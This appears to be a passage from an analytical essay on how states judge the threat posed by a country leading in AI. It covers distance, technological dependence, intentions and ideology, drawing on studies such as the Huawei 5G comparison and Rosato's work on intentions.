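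As evidence, they note that Chinese companies supply AI surveillance systems to 63 countries, most of them in Africa and Latin America, and have built telecommunications networks, data centres and payment systems on several continents. Chinese investors have also bought technology companies far from China, such as the German robot-maker Kuka and the British chip designer Imagination. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that a threat can now start anywhere, so states no longer have to be near China to fear it.

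This argument is about reach, and it includes no test of whether distant states fear China as much as its neighbours do. A government that buys a Chinese surveillance system has let Chinese technology in, but the purchase suggests it was not very worried. The argument also contains the claim that AI helps armed forces control land, sea and air, which should make a nearby army more dangerous. Showing that proximity has lost its effect would require comparing states at different distances from China and finding that they respond in the same way.

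### A test with Huawei's 5G equipment

In *The US Way or Huawei?*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) compared 70 states to find out why some accepted 5G equipment from Huawei while others kept it out, as Washington was urging. They chose states from the top third of the world's economies by size. They searched news reports, mostly from the year before 15 October 2021, for each government's position and scored each state from 1 to 4.

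| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use without apparent restrictions | 18 | Indonesia, Russia, Thailand |
| 2 | Open approach, with full use likely later | 23 | Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or main operators chose other suppliers | 23 | Germany, India, Vietnam |
| 4 | Full government ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Poland |

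To explain the scores, they used ordered logit, a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing. It estimates how much each factor changes the odds that a state falls into a category of stronger rejection. One version of the model tested balance-of-threat theory using each state's economic output, military spending, distance from its capital to Beijing, and whether that distance was under 6,000 kilometres. It left out perceived intent. China's strength is the same for all 70 states, so distance is the variable in this version closest to Walt's theory.

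Distance had no detectable effect. The coefficient was −0.013 per thousand kilometres, with a standard error of 0.056. Ties to the United States predicted rejection of Huawei much better. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance of using Huawei without restrictions was 44% for a state with the fewest American troops and 5% for a state with the most. It was 31% for a state that bought no American arms and 7.5% for the state that relied on them most. A formal alliance or partnership with Washington also predicted rejection, but less clearly.

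This null result does not show that distance has no effect, because seventy states are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. For two states outside China's neighbourhood, the estimate implies that one 10,000 kilometres farther from Beijing than the other has about 12% lower odds of being in a more rejecting category. But the 95% confidence interval runs from odds about 70% lower to odds 2.6 times as high.

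The average could also hide two real effects that cancel out. Christie and colleagues hypothesised that a state that feels threatened may either balance by rejecting Huawei or bandwagon by accepting it. China's neighbours covered the full range of responses. Japan banned the company, India and Vietnam avoided it, and Kazakhstan and the Philippines used it freely. The coefficient for being within 6,000 kilometres was −1.100, which suggests greater acceptance, but its standard error of 0.703 is too large for much confidence. Smaller economies were also more accepting, which is consistent with Walt's expectation that weak states are more likely to bandwagon.

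The result for American ties also has problems. One way for a state to score 3 was to sign a 5G security agreement with the United States, so part of the link between American ties and rejection comes from the scoring. Christie and colleagues also put troops and distance in separate versions of the model, so they never compared the two directly. And proximity partly explains where the troops are. Washington stationed forces in West Germany because Soviet armies were close, and it keeps them in South Korea because North Korea is close. Poland, Romania and Sweden, three of the six states with full bans, are far from China but close to Russia. They may have sided with Washington over Chinese equipment because they needed American protection from Russia.

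Two more points call for caution. The published table gives five cut points, the thresholds between categories, but a four-step scale needs only three. The coefficients may therefore come from a six-step version that Christie and colleagues also ran, though they say its results were much the same. The scores also describe a single day, and by the following May, Turkey had moved closer to Huawei and Canada had banned it.

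The study is therefore good evidence against a simple rule that states nearer to China reject its technology more. It is weaker evidence about AI in general because 5G equipment, unlike a missile, becomes a danger only after a state has let it in, and distance doesn't make the supply contract harder to sign.

### Where attacks come from

Distance still seems to matter, even for cyberattacks. They are the best case for the view that it doesn't, since they need neither a shared border nor the victim's permission. But Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, found that most cyber disputes between rival states were regional. They counted 110 incidents and 45 disputes, and only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals had any cyber conflict.

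States choose targets for political reasons, and neighbours have more to quarrel about than distant states do. In 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and a flood of traffic then knocked the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries offline. The traffic came from hijacked computers in many countries, but the quarrel was with neighbouring Russia, which denied responsibility.

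One weakness of the finding is that many rivals are neighbours, so a count of attacks between rivals will include many regional ones even if nearness has no influence of its own. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) objects more generally to studying cyber conflict through pairs of rival states, because this leaves out much of what shapes it, including the companies and criminal groups involved. A later version of the same data also shows that cyber conflict is less local than physical conflict. The 26 states with cyber incidents form a single connected network, while physical conflict includes isolated pairs such as Colombia and Venezuela.

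The data, which cover 2001 to 2011, also predate capable AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and that AI is removing it. If governments attacked mostly their neighbours because they had few hackers and used them where it mattered most, AI would let them attack many distant targets as well. If they did so because their quarrels were local, AI would give them better tools for attacking the same neighbours. Both explanations are plausible, and these data cannot show which is right.

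The effect of distance is much clearer for physical force. Even a drone flown by software has to take off within range of its target. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers at an air base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from its border, but it first had to smuggle the drones close to the base in lorries. Long-range missiles overcame distance decades ago, but they cannot occupy a country. An invading army still needs fuel, food and replacements brought to it.

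AI could make proximity more important in some respects. The cheapest drones have short ranges, so a leading AI state that learned to build and direct them in very large numbers would endanger its neighbours far more than states on other continents. Better Chinese software for targeting and landing troops would be an immediate danger to Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point, but not to Brazil. Defense Priorities' *The balance of power* notes that the United States, China and Russia are each strongest in their own region, and none of AI's military uses so far seems likely to change that.

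Digital systems also have physical locations. In 2023 Taiwan's Matsu islands, which lie just off the Chinese coast, lost most of their internet access for weeks after two undersea cables broke. Taiwanese officials blamed Chinese ships, though they did not establish that the damage was deliberate. A distant country's cables are harder for China to reach.

The slope of Boulding's gradient therefore depends on the kind of force. It is almost flat for a cyberattack but still steep for an army. An AI lead raises the threat to distant states mainly through what the leading state can do over a network.

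### Dependence as another kind of closeness

Some of that power comes from services the leader already provides. A country may run its hospitals, banks and tax office on a leader's models and cloud services. The leader can then do serious harm by withdrawing them, without hacking into anything. In Boulding's terms, these services are rather like a forward base that the country has agreed to host.

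The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article on what they called weaponised interdependence. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, a state that controls the hub of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman's examples were the system banks use to send each other payment messages and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits the same pattern, with a few firms in one or two countries as the hub.

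In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, which showed how quickly a government can use a chokepoint. The Commerce Department sent the order by letter on 12 June, without publishing criteria or exempting allies. Two weeks later it exempted some trusted partners for one of the models, and foreign users regained access to the other on 1 July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, lawyers saw the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of model files.

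Dependence, like proximity, affects how easily one state's power reaches another, but a country can change its suppliers and cannot change its location. States that distrust a leader will avoid relying on it, so a finding that dependent states are friendly to the leader would not show that dependence made them friendly.

Researchers would also have to measure dependence separately from fear to keep the concept from becoming too loose. They could record what share of a country's AI computing runs on chips, data centres and models under one leading state's legal control, and how many months the country would need to replace them. A country that could switch in a week is much less exposed than one that would need five years, even if both buy everything from the same supplier.

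### Whether dependence breeds fear or compliance

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives the less dependent side power over the more dependent one. A small country that sells most of its exports to a large one will tend to accommodate that country's foreign policy, sometimes without an explicit demand. If AI works the same way, states that rely on a leading state's models will follow that state's wishes.

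The Huawei study gives this idea mixed support. States that relied on the United States for security tended to do what it asked, and American officials had warned that intelligence sharing and military ties were at stake. But trade with the United States had no detectable effect on a state's position. Of the six trade measures that Christie and colleagues tried, only the share of imports from China mattered, and states with a higher share were somewhat more accepting of Huawei. Governments seem to have complied much more for protection than for trade. Access to AI models might turn out to be more like protection or more like trade.

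The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou and the European Union built Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the possibility of losing access was enough to make others that relied on GPS build these alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They expect AI to produce the same duplication, because no promise of continued access is fully credible, and add that repeated coercion speeds up the search for alternatives.

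Galileo also shows how limited such a response can be. Its European sponsors wanted a system that Washington could not switch off, but most of them remained in NATO and kept using GPS. They were hedging by reducing a vulnerability, not joining anyone against the United States. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, but initial services began only in 2016, and until then its future users depended on GPS as much as before.

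A dependent state may therefore comply at first and leave later. If it cannot replace a service this year, it has good reason to avoid offending its supplier and equally good reason to look for another. How soon it can leave depends on what it is replacing. Encryption software spread so easily that the US government had largely given up restricting its export by 2000, and Chinese open-weight models spread in much the same way. But the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing the next version, so a country that uses Chinese models to escape American control would still depend on a foreign government for improvements.

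### Vietnam, Estonia and Brazil

Three secondary states show how distance and dependence combine. They face the same two AI leaders, but each has a different reason to worry about proximity.

| | Distance to Beijing | Distance to Washington | Nearest great power | Position on Huawei by late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 2,300 km | 13,300 km | China | No official ban, but operators avoided it |
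| Estonia | 6,400 km | 7,000 km | Russia | 5G security declaration with the United States |
| Brazil | 16,900 km | 6,800 km | United States | Open, with Huawei in most of its 4G network |

Vietnam has the most traditional reason to fear a Chinese lead. It shares a land border with China, fought a war against it in 1979 and disputes islands with it in the South China Sea. Chinese drones and ships do not need to travel far to reach it. Yet Vietnam buys more from China than from any other country, and its defence policy rules out military alliances and foreign bases, so it cannot count on American troops. In keeping with this position, the government announced no ban on Huawei, and in January 2020 a Vietnamese company presented its own 5G network. Building at home reduced Vietnam's exposure to China without publicly taking Washington's side. Because no law required this choice, a later government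 could easily reverse it.

Estonia is outside the sample of 70 states, though its 2019 declaration with the United States would have earned it at least a 3. Estonia borders Russia and relies on NATO, which gives it a strong reason to accept American advice about Chinese equipment. Its distance from Beijing explains little about that choice. Its government is among the most digital in the world, but it still worries about physical invasion. It keeps copies of essential state records in a data centre in Luxembourg so the state could keep working if an enemy seized the servers in Tallinn.

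Brazil is closer to the United States than to China and has little to fear from a Chinese army. Its main concern has been what others can do through networks. In 2013 newspapers reported that American intelligence had monitored President Dilma Rousseff's communications, and she called off a state visit to Washington. Brazil then backed a new undersea cable to Portugal, partly so that its traffic to Europe could bypass the United States. It also resisted American pressure to exclude Huawei. With no great power threatening its territory, Brazil could buy from both the United States and China and bargain with each.

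American policy has not always distinguished between these countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted states into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment, denied nearly all access to countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. It put Estonia, an American treaty ally, in the middle tier with Vietnam and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

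Such a restriction would affect the three governments differently. Brazil could turn to Chinese suppliers at little risk to its security. Vietnam could do so only by relying more on the neighbour it fears most. Estonia would find it hardest to object, because the state restricting its chip supply would also be protecting it from Russia.

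## Perceived intent: whether states can know what a great power wants

A country that relies on a leading state's AI, or is vulnerable to its hackers, is in danger only if the leading state would use these advantages against it. Brazil, Vietnam and Estonia therefore have to judge what Washington and Beijing want. In Walt's theory, these judgments affect their choice of allies even if the judgments are wrong. But if no government could have good grounds for such judgments, a cautious government might ignore intent and consider only power.

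A great power's current plans may differ from its plans in ten years, and from what it would want if it became much stronger. Evidence about one of these can be useless for judging the others. At Locarno in 1925, Germany accepted its borders with France and Belgium but would not give the same guarantee for its border with Poland. Other governments could be fairly sure that the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, was not about to start a war, but they could not know that Hitler would take power eight years later. They could also only guess what Stresemann himself would have done about Poland with a larger army.

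### Rosato's case against confidence

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions. By intentions he means a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He made the case in an article, *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), and summarised it in a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

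He starts from the fact that such plans are secret. Even in a democracy, only a handful of officials know them, and those officials can lie if asked. Other states therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, either about what kind of state they are dealing with or about how it behaves.

Rosato thinks that knowing what kind of state a great power is reveals little about its intentions. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination. Even a state known to seek only security could be dangerous, because it might pursue security by eliminating its rivals. He is equally sceptical of inferences from ideology or democratic institutions.

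In his view, behaviour is no better a guide to intent. Great powers seldom disarm much, because doing so could leave them vulnerable and suggest they lack resolve. They have too many military tasks to buy only defensive weapons, and governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Membership of international institutions is weak evidence of intent when powerful members can break the rules. Past conduct is a good guide only if the same leaders, with the same goals, face the same circumstances again.

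Rosato is partly wrong about institutions. He claims that the major security institutions, including the United Nations, have not required members to renounce force explicitly, but Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges them to refrain from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. His claim about punishment is stronger, since each permanent member of the Security Council can veto measures against itself.

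States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to seem peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may want to seem dangerous to deter attack. Every great power knows this, so it discounts what the others say.

Rosato considers future intentions the hardest to know. Even a government that knew another's current plans would not know its later ones, because new leaders take office, existing leaders change their minds, and shifts in power or technology give states reason to reconsider. He concludes that the United States and China will compete intensely if China keeps rising, whatever either does to reassure the other.

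In his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Sebastian Rosato tests the argument on relationships that other scholars cite as examples of trust, such as Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security. Britain and the Soviet Union did eventually stop competing, but Rosato attributes this to a shortage of resources, not to trust (Irfan 2023, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*).

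The British case can also support a more hopeful reading. Britain lacked the resources to compete everywhere, so it left the United States unopposed and competed with Germany, partly because the United States was farther away. To make that choice, Britain only had to judge that Germany was more dangerous, which is much easier than being sure that the United States was harmless. A secondary state choosing between two AI leaders faces the same kind of comparison.

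### How much confidence a state needs

In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato that states need only probabilities good enough to base a decision on, not certainty, and that some evidence changes those probabilities.

The more a state stands to lose by misplacing its trust, the more confident it must be that another state is benign before trusting it. Suppose a state gains G by trusting a benign state, loses L by trusting an aggressive one, and gets nothing if it stays on its guard. If p is the probability that the other state is benign, trusting it has the higher expected value when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, the threshold is 50%. If the gain stays at 10, the threshold rises to 80% for a loss of 40 and 99% for a loss of 990.

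The reply to Rosato works well for trade disputes and minor border quarrels, but much less well when a state could lose its independence by being wrong, because the state then needs close to the level of confidence that Rosato says nobody can have.

In a post on Duck of Minerva, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because American leaders could not be certain that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and expected a war to cost little compared with the possible consequences of letting Iraq have them. Iraq turned out to have none, which shows how a government that demands near-certainty before it trusts another can easily end up fighting a danger that does not exist.

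Officials may also be unable to estimate these probabilities. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that analysts can assess uncertainty in clear and structured ways and that leaders can use these assessments in high-stakes decisions, although officials often avoid making them. But political psychologists have long held that officials are overconfident in their judgements, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studies that overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials. Suppose a government needs to be 90% sure before it trusts a rival. If its analysts are right only 80% of the time when they claim to be 95% sure, it will trust rivals that it should not.

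Some optimists answer that several weak clues can add up to a strong one, an argument that Rosato examines in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book. They are right if the clues are independent. An observer who starts at 50% and sees three independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a benign state as from an aggressive one, should end up about 89% sure that the state is benign. But an aggressive state trying to deceive would arrange all three together. They would then be worth little more than one clue, and the observer should be only about 67% sure. The most useful evidence is therefore something that a deceiver would have to sacrifice too much to fake.

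### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intent because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Andrew Kydd, one of the scholars who replied to Rosato, built a theory of reassurance on this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. Other states cannot see whether a state is trustworthy, and they will cooperate with it only if they think it is likely enough to be.

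Suppose that a state can give up an offensive force in order to be trusted.

| | Value of being trusted | Cost of giving up the force | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Aggressive state | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The aggressive state values trust slightly more than the benign state does, because it could take advantage of a trusting neighbour. But it needs the force for its conquests, so it would lose much more by giving the force up. Only the benign state does so, which lets observers infer that it is benign. A promise not to attack would reveal nothing, because both states could make it without giving anything up.

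The size of the cut matters too. If losses are proportional to the share of the force a state gives up, the benign state loses 1 by giving up half and the aggressive state loses 4.5. If half were enough to earn full trust, the aggressive state would also give up half and come out 1.5 ahead. Its loss exceeds the 6 it gains from trust only if the cut is more than two-thirds of the force. In Kydd's theory, a reassuring step must be large enough to deter an untrustworthy state but small enough that a trustworthy one will risk it.

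Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same, and the last Soviet units left Afghanistan two months later. Kydd argues that acts like these won American trust that words had not won.

But words can sometimes carry information. In 1876 Russia privately asked whether Germany would stay neutral if Russia fought Austria-Hungary. Germany gave a noncommittal reply that staked none of its public reputation, yet Russia took it seriously and came to terms with Austria-Hungary. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that costless diplomatic statements can be informative because a state that gives a partner an unwelcome answer risks driving it away. This reasoning helps less with reassurance, since a friendly statement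 carries no such risk and an aggressive state will make it as readily as a benign one.

### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

A costly signal also has to convince the people who receive it. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how American officials judged Soviet intentions under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to find out whether observers relied on an adversary's military strength, on costly actions such as invasions and treaties, or on whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice.

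Her evidence fits the last of these best. Political leaders relied heavily on what they already believed and on their impressions from meeting the other side. They paid attention to tone of voice and mood as well as words. British ministers gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, though he gave up nothing by making them. Meeting Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union and gave Reagan a context for interpreting the acts that required Gorbachev to give something up.

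The same acts did not persuade everyone. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, went on believing that the Soviet Union was expansionist whatever Gorbachev did. Officials could also err by discounting hostile acts. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter changed his mind drastically, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic. Yarhi-Milo accepts that costly signals influenced some people, but shows that a signal's effect also depends on who receives it.

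Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated from Germany's rate of military expansion that it would not be ready for war before January 1942. Seven months later the military attaché in Berlin looked at the same army and expected war in the autumn of 1939. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, making assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then inferring Soviet intentions from the forecast.

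Leaders made little use of this work when they judged intentions. Stansfield Turner, who directed American intelligence under President Carter, recalled that he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than the analysts did, because Carter had met him.

These findings support Walt's decision to treat perceived intent as separate from power, since leaders did not simply infer a rival's intent from its power. They also mean that perceived intent is harder to measure, because officials in the same government can hold incompatible views of the same rival. However, all three cases concern democracies judging hostile autocracies, and a small state judging its protector may look at different evidence. Yarhi-Milo also did not try to establish whether the observers were right.

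### How states act when they cannot tell

David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, found that uncertain states often cooperate, whereas Rosato expects them to compete. Edelstein's 2002 article, *Managing Uncertainty*, and 2017 book, *Over the Horizon*, examine how established powers treated rising ones. Other states tended to trade with a rising power and accommodate it while its aims were unclear, and turned to competition once they were convinced that its aims were hostile.

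In his explanation, cooperating with a rising power brings immediate benefits, while the danger is years away and may never arrive. Opposing it requires sacrifices now for benefits that come later, if at all. A leader mainly concerned with the next few years will therefore tend to put the problem off. The rising power also gains from delay because it will be stronger later, so it has good reason to seem agreeable in the meantime.

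Edelstein's work weakens Rosato's argument by showing that uncertainty alone does not force states to compete, but it does not show that waiting was wise. The other great powers that accommodated Germany in the 1920s and early 1930s benefited for a while and then faced a much stronger enemy. Scholars also need evidence other than the cooperation itself that leaders were thinking in the short term, or the explanation becomes circular.

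Edelstein's reasoning implies that other governments will keep buying the leader's services and leave the problem to their successors if they expect an AI lead to matter only in twenty years. If they expect it to become decisive in two or three years, the danger is soon enough to worry them now, and uncertainty about the leader's intentions gives them a reason to act quickly.

### Why AI makes intent harder to read

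The offensive force in the example was useful mainly for attack, so a benign state lost little by giving it up. A state that gave up its best general-purpose AI models or much of its computing power would also lose scientific research and economic growth. Suppose this raised the benign state's loss from 2 to 8. The trust it gained would still be worth only 5, so it would keep its AI, just as an aggressive state would, and observers could not tell the two apart by their refusal. To reveal intent, a signal has to restrict aggressive uses much more than peaceful ones, which is difficult to arrange when the same system serves both.

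Secrecy is also a more ambiguous sign of a government's intent in AI than in missile production, because AI companies routinely hide their methods from commercial rivals. Since private firms do much of the work, it is not always clear whose intentions matter. Irfan asks how several leaders' plans add up to the intention of a state, and in AI the relevant leaders include company executives who may disagree with their government.

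Foreign observers may ignore such disagreements. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the London company DeepMind. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind and its American owner were both private firms. Officials in Beijing could likewise take an American executive's boast about overtaking the world as evidence of what the US government wants, and officials in Washington could interpret a Chinese founder's boast the same way.

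A change of leadership can make good evidence of a state's intent obsolete. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. In most models of signalling, a state's character stays fixed, so a signal sent today remains valid. But an American election can replace the people who sent it, as shown by the withdrawal of the 2025 chip rule within four months. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, so outsiders don't know when to expect a new leader and have little idea of what a successor would want. A leader who stays in power may also become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

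It is even harder to discover what a state would want if it had far more power. Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem is that a signal sent under today's constraints may reveal little about a state that has escaped them. Suppose, in the earlier example, that being trusted would let an aggressive state go on building AI undisturbed until it had a decisive strategic advantage, and that this raised the value of trust from 6 to 30. The state would give up its offensive force, losing 9 but still gaining 21 overall. The benign state would do the same for its own reasons, so giving up the force would no longer distinguish the two.

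One contribution to *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, an exchange between Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it has acted more often and accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown, citing China's clashes with its neighbours. If that is right, a state can become more threatening without changing its goals.

The nearest American precedent for a decisive strategic advantage is the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, which is some evidence of restraint. But it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response, so the episode doesn't show what Washington would have done if victory had been safe and certain. No government has ever held a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals, and it is quite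 possible that neither Washington nor Beijing has decided what it would do with one, in which case even successful spying could not reveal their plans to other states.

### What observers can infer about an AI leader

Observers can learn a good deal about how a leader is behaving now, including whether it cuts off customers, hacks their ministries, or is putting AI into forces that could invade a neighbour. They can also compare the two leaders on each point. Preparations for an invasion are hard to hide, so their absence is fairly good evidence about the next few months. None of this requires the confidence that Rosato demands, although Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that the officials who receive the evidence will often see what they expected to see.

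Forecasts become less reliable over longer periods. Suppose a benign leader has a 3% chance each year of turning hostile. The chance that it stays benign throughout is about 86% over five years but only 40% over thirty. A state that could build up its defences or find new allies within five years can work with the shorter forecast, because it can withdraw its trust if the leader changes. Confidence about the distant future matters most to a state that could not respond later.

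If the leading AI state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, other governments would have to judge in advance how its future rulers would use power that nobody has held. Today's evidence is almost no help in making that judgment, so they would have good reason to give more weight to the leader's capabilities and less to its reputation. Being seen as benign should protect the leader while its lead is modest and other states still have time to respond, but this protection should weaken as the lead grows.

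## Ideological distance as a source of perceived threat

Governments that cannot verify what a leading state wants may judge it by its form of government. A democracy might expect another democracy to use an AI lead with restraint, while a one-party state might expect a democracy to use its lead against the party. Walt thought ideology mattered less to alliances than most officials believed. Mark Haas, an American political scientist, thinks ideology often determines which powers leaders fear.

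### Why Walt gave ideology a minor role

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt found that ideology was not a powerful cause of alignment. If it had been, he points out, virtually every Marxist government and leftist movement would have been a reliable Soviet asset. In his account, states follow their ideological preferences mainly when they feel safe, and when they feel threatened they take help from whoever offers it. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, but he went to Beijing in 1972 because the American and Chinese governments both feared Moscow.

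Walt also argued that some ideologies divide the states that share them. Pan-Arabism called for a single Arab state, so every ruler but one would have had to give up power. Under Soviet communism, Moscow expected other parties to follow its lead, but Yugoslavia refused in 1948. China allied with Moscow in 1950 but broke with it openly about ten years later. Monarchies can cooperate more easily with one another, as can liberal democracies, because their principles do not require one state to obey another. A group of democracies could still split over AI if its members had to accept one state's control of their chips and models.

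Critics disagree about how much room Walt's theory leaves for ideology. According to *Beyond Power Politics*, an article on ideology and threat perception, Michael Barnett complained in 1996 that balance-of-threat approaches largely reduce threat to power. Legro and Moravcsik objected that Walt had counted aggressive ideologies as part of perceived intent. To settle how much ideology matters, researchers have to separate it from both power and conduct, since a hostile ideology and hostile behaviour often appear together.

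### Haas's theory of ideological distance

Ideological distance is the gap between two governments' principles of legitimate domestic rule. Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789-1989* that this gap affects how threatening leaders find each other, whatever the balance of power.

Ideological distance increases perceived threat partly because leaders assume that a like-minded government shares their interests and that one with opposing principles will eventually turn on them. They therefore interpret an ambiguous act, such as a military exercise, more harshly when an ideological enemy carries it out. Ideological distance also makes misunderstanding more likely, because each side distrusts what the other tells it.

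The other main reason is fear of subversion. When a rival system succeeds abroad, it encourages people at home who would like to adopt it. A ruler can lose power this way without an invasion, so a distant and peaceful state may still seem dangerous. Leaders also have an incentive to spread their own system, which would leave them with fewer ideological enemies. But the governments they target will see this as an attack on their survival.

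In this theory, a great power can look benign to one government and hostile to another even if it treats both alike. An American lead in AI would worry China's Communist Party more than it would worry Canada's cabinet, though Canada is much closer to the United States and more exposed to its power.

### Britain, France and the Soviet Union in the 1930s

Haas's case studies include the years before the Second World War, when Britain and France needed an ally against Germany, and the Soviet Union was the obvious candidate. France signed a mutual assistance treaty with Moscow in May 1935, but the French and Soviet armies never agreed on how to fight together. Britain and France were still negotiating with the Soviet Union in August 1939, when Stalin made his pact with Hitler.

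The division between French parties is the best evidence that ideology affected how politicians perceived threats. The lower house approved the Franco-Soviet treaty in February 1936 by 353 votes to 164, with most of the opposition on the right. Many French conservatives came to fear that fighting a war beside the Soviet Union would bring revolution to France, especially after a left-wing coalition won the 1936 election and a wave of strikes followed. The left was generally more willing to work with Moscow. Power and proximity cannot explain this disagreement, because politicians on both sides faced the same German army on the same border.

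There were also good military reasons for doubt. Stalin had purged much of his high command in 1937 and 1938, and Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory to reach Germany. These reasons can explain why the alliance failed, but they explain the division between left and right only if the two sides weighed them differently. Chamberlain wrote privately in March 1939 that he distrusted Soviet motives and doubted the Soviet army's ability to attack. His distrust may have made him more willing to believe the army was weak.

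The events of June 1941 fit Walt's theory better. Winston Churchill had opposed communism since the Russian Revolution, but he promised to help the Soviet Union on the day Germany invaded it. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, explains such cases partly by the nature of the ideological differences and partly by regime vulnerability, meaning how easily a state's own ideology could change. Britain had little reason to fear a communist revolution in 1941, so Churchill could work with Stalin at little domestic risk. But Britain had been fighting Germany for almost two years, and Walt would expect a state in that position to accept any ally, so the case doesn't show which explanation is right.

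### Why governments promote their own system abroad

John Owen, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has studied what governments do about such fears. His book *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* examines more than 200 cases over five centuries in which a state used force to promote a form of government in another country, according to the University of Virginia (2010). In a later essay, *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen stresses that liberal democracies are not unusual in this. Monarchies, communist and fascist states, and earlier Catholic and Protestant states did the same.

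Owen found that these governments acted partly from conviction and partly from self-interest. Suppressing a rival ideology in a neighbouring state could make a government safer at home and increase its influence over that state. In 1849 Russia sent a large army to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary. Tsar Nicholas I feared that revolution would spread to the Poles under his own rule, some of whom were fighting for Hungary. If he had cared only about relative power, he might have welcomed the collapse of a rival empire.

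Owen's cases support Haas's claim about subversion, since governments spent money and sacrificed lives to prevent it. They do not show how often ideology leads to force, because a collection of interventions omits the many times governments tolerated a neighbour with a hostile ideology. They also leave open whether leaders would have intervened in states too strong to invade. Neither the United States nor China could safely impose a new government on the other, so each would have to use other means, such as broadcasting, funding sympathisers or controlling technology.

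### Experiments on regime type

In a historical case, a rival's ideology is usually hard to separate from its power and conduct, but an experiment can vary one and hold the others fixed. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults about an unnamed country that was close to building a nuclear bomb and had refused to stop. Respondents read that its motives were unclear. Some, chosen at random, read that it was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. The descriptions also gave details such as its alliances, so that respondents had less reason to guess these from its form of government.

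| | Respondents | Support for a strike on a non-democracy | Support for a strike on a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 762 | 34.2% | 20.9% | −13.3 points |
| United States | 1,273 | 53.3% | 41.9% | −11.4 points |

Tomz and Weeks found that respondents were less likely to support a strike on a democracy, mainly because they saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it less moral to attack one. Respondents did not expect a strike on a democracy to cost much more or to be more likely to fail. This is direct evidence that regime type changes perceived intent. But about two Americans in five would still have supported attacking a democracy, so sharing a form of government removed only part of the perceived threat.

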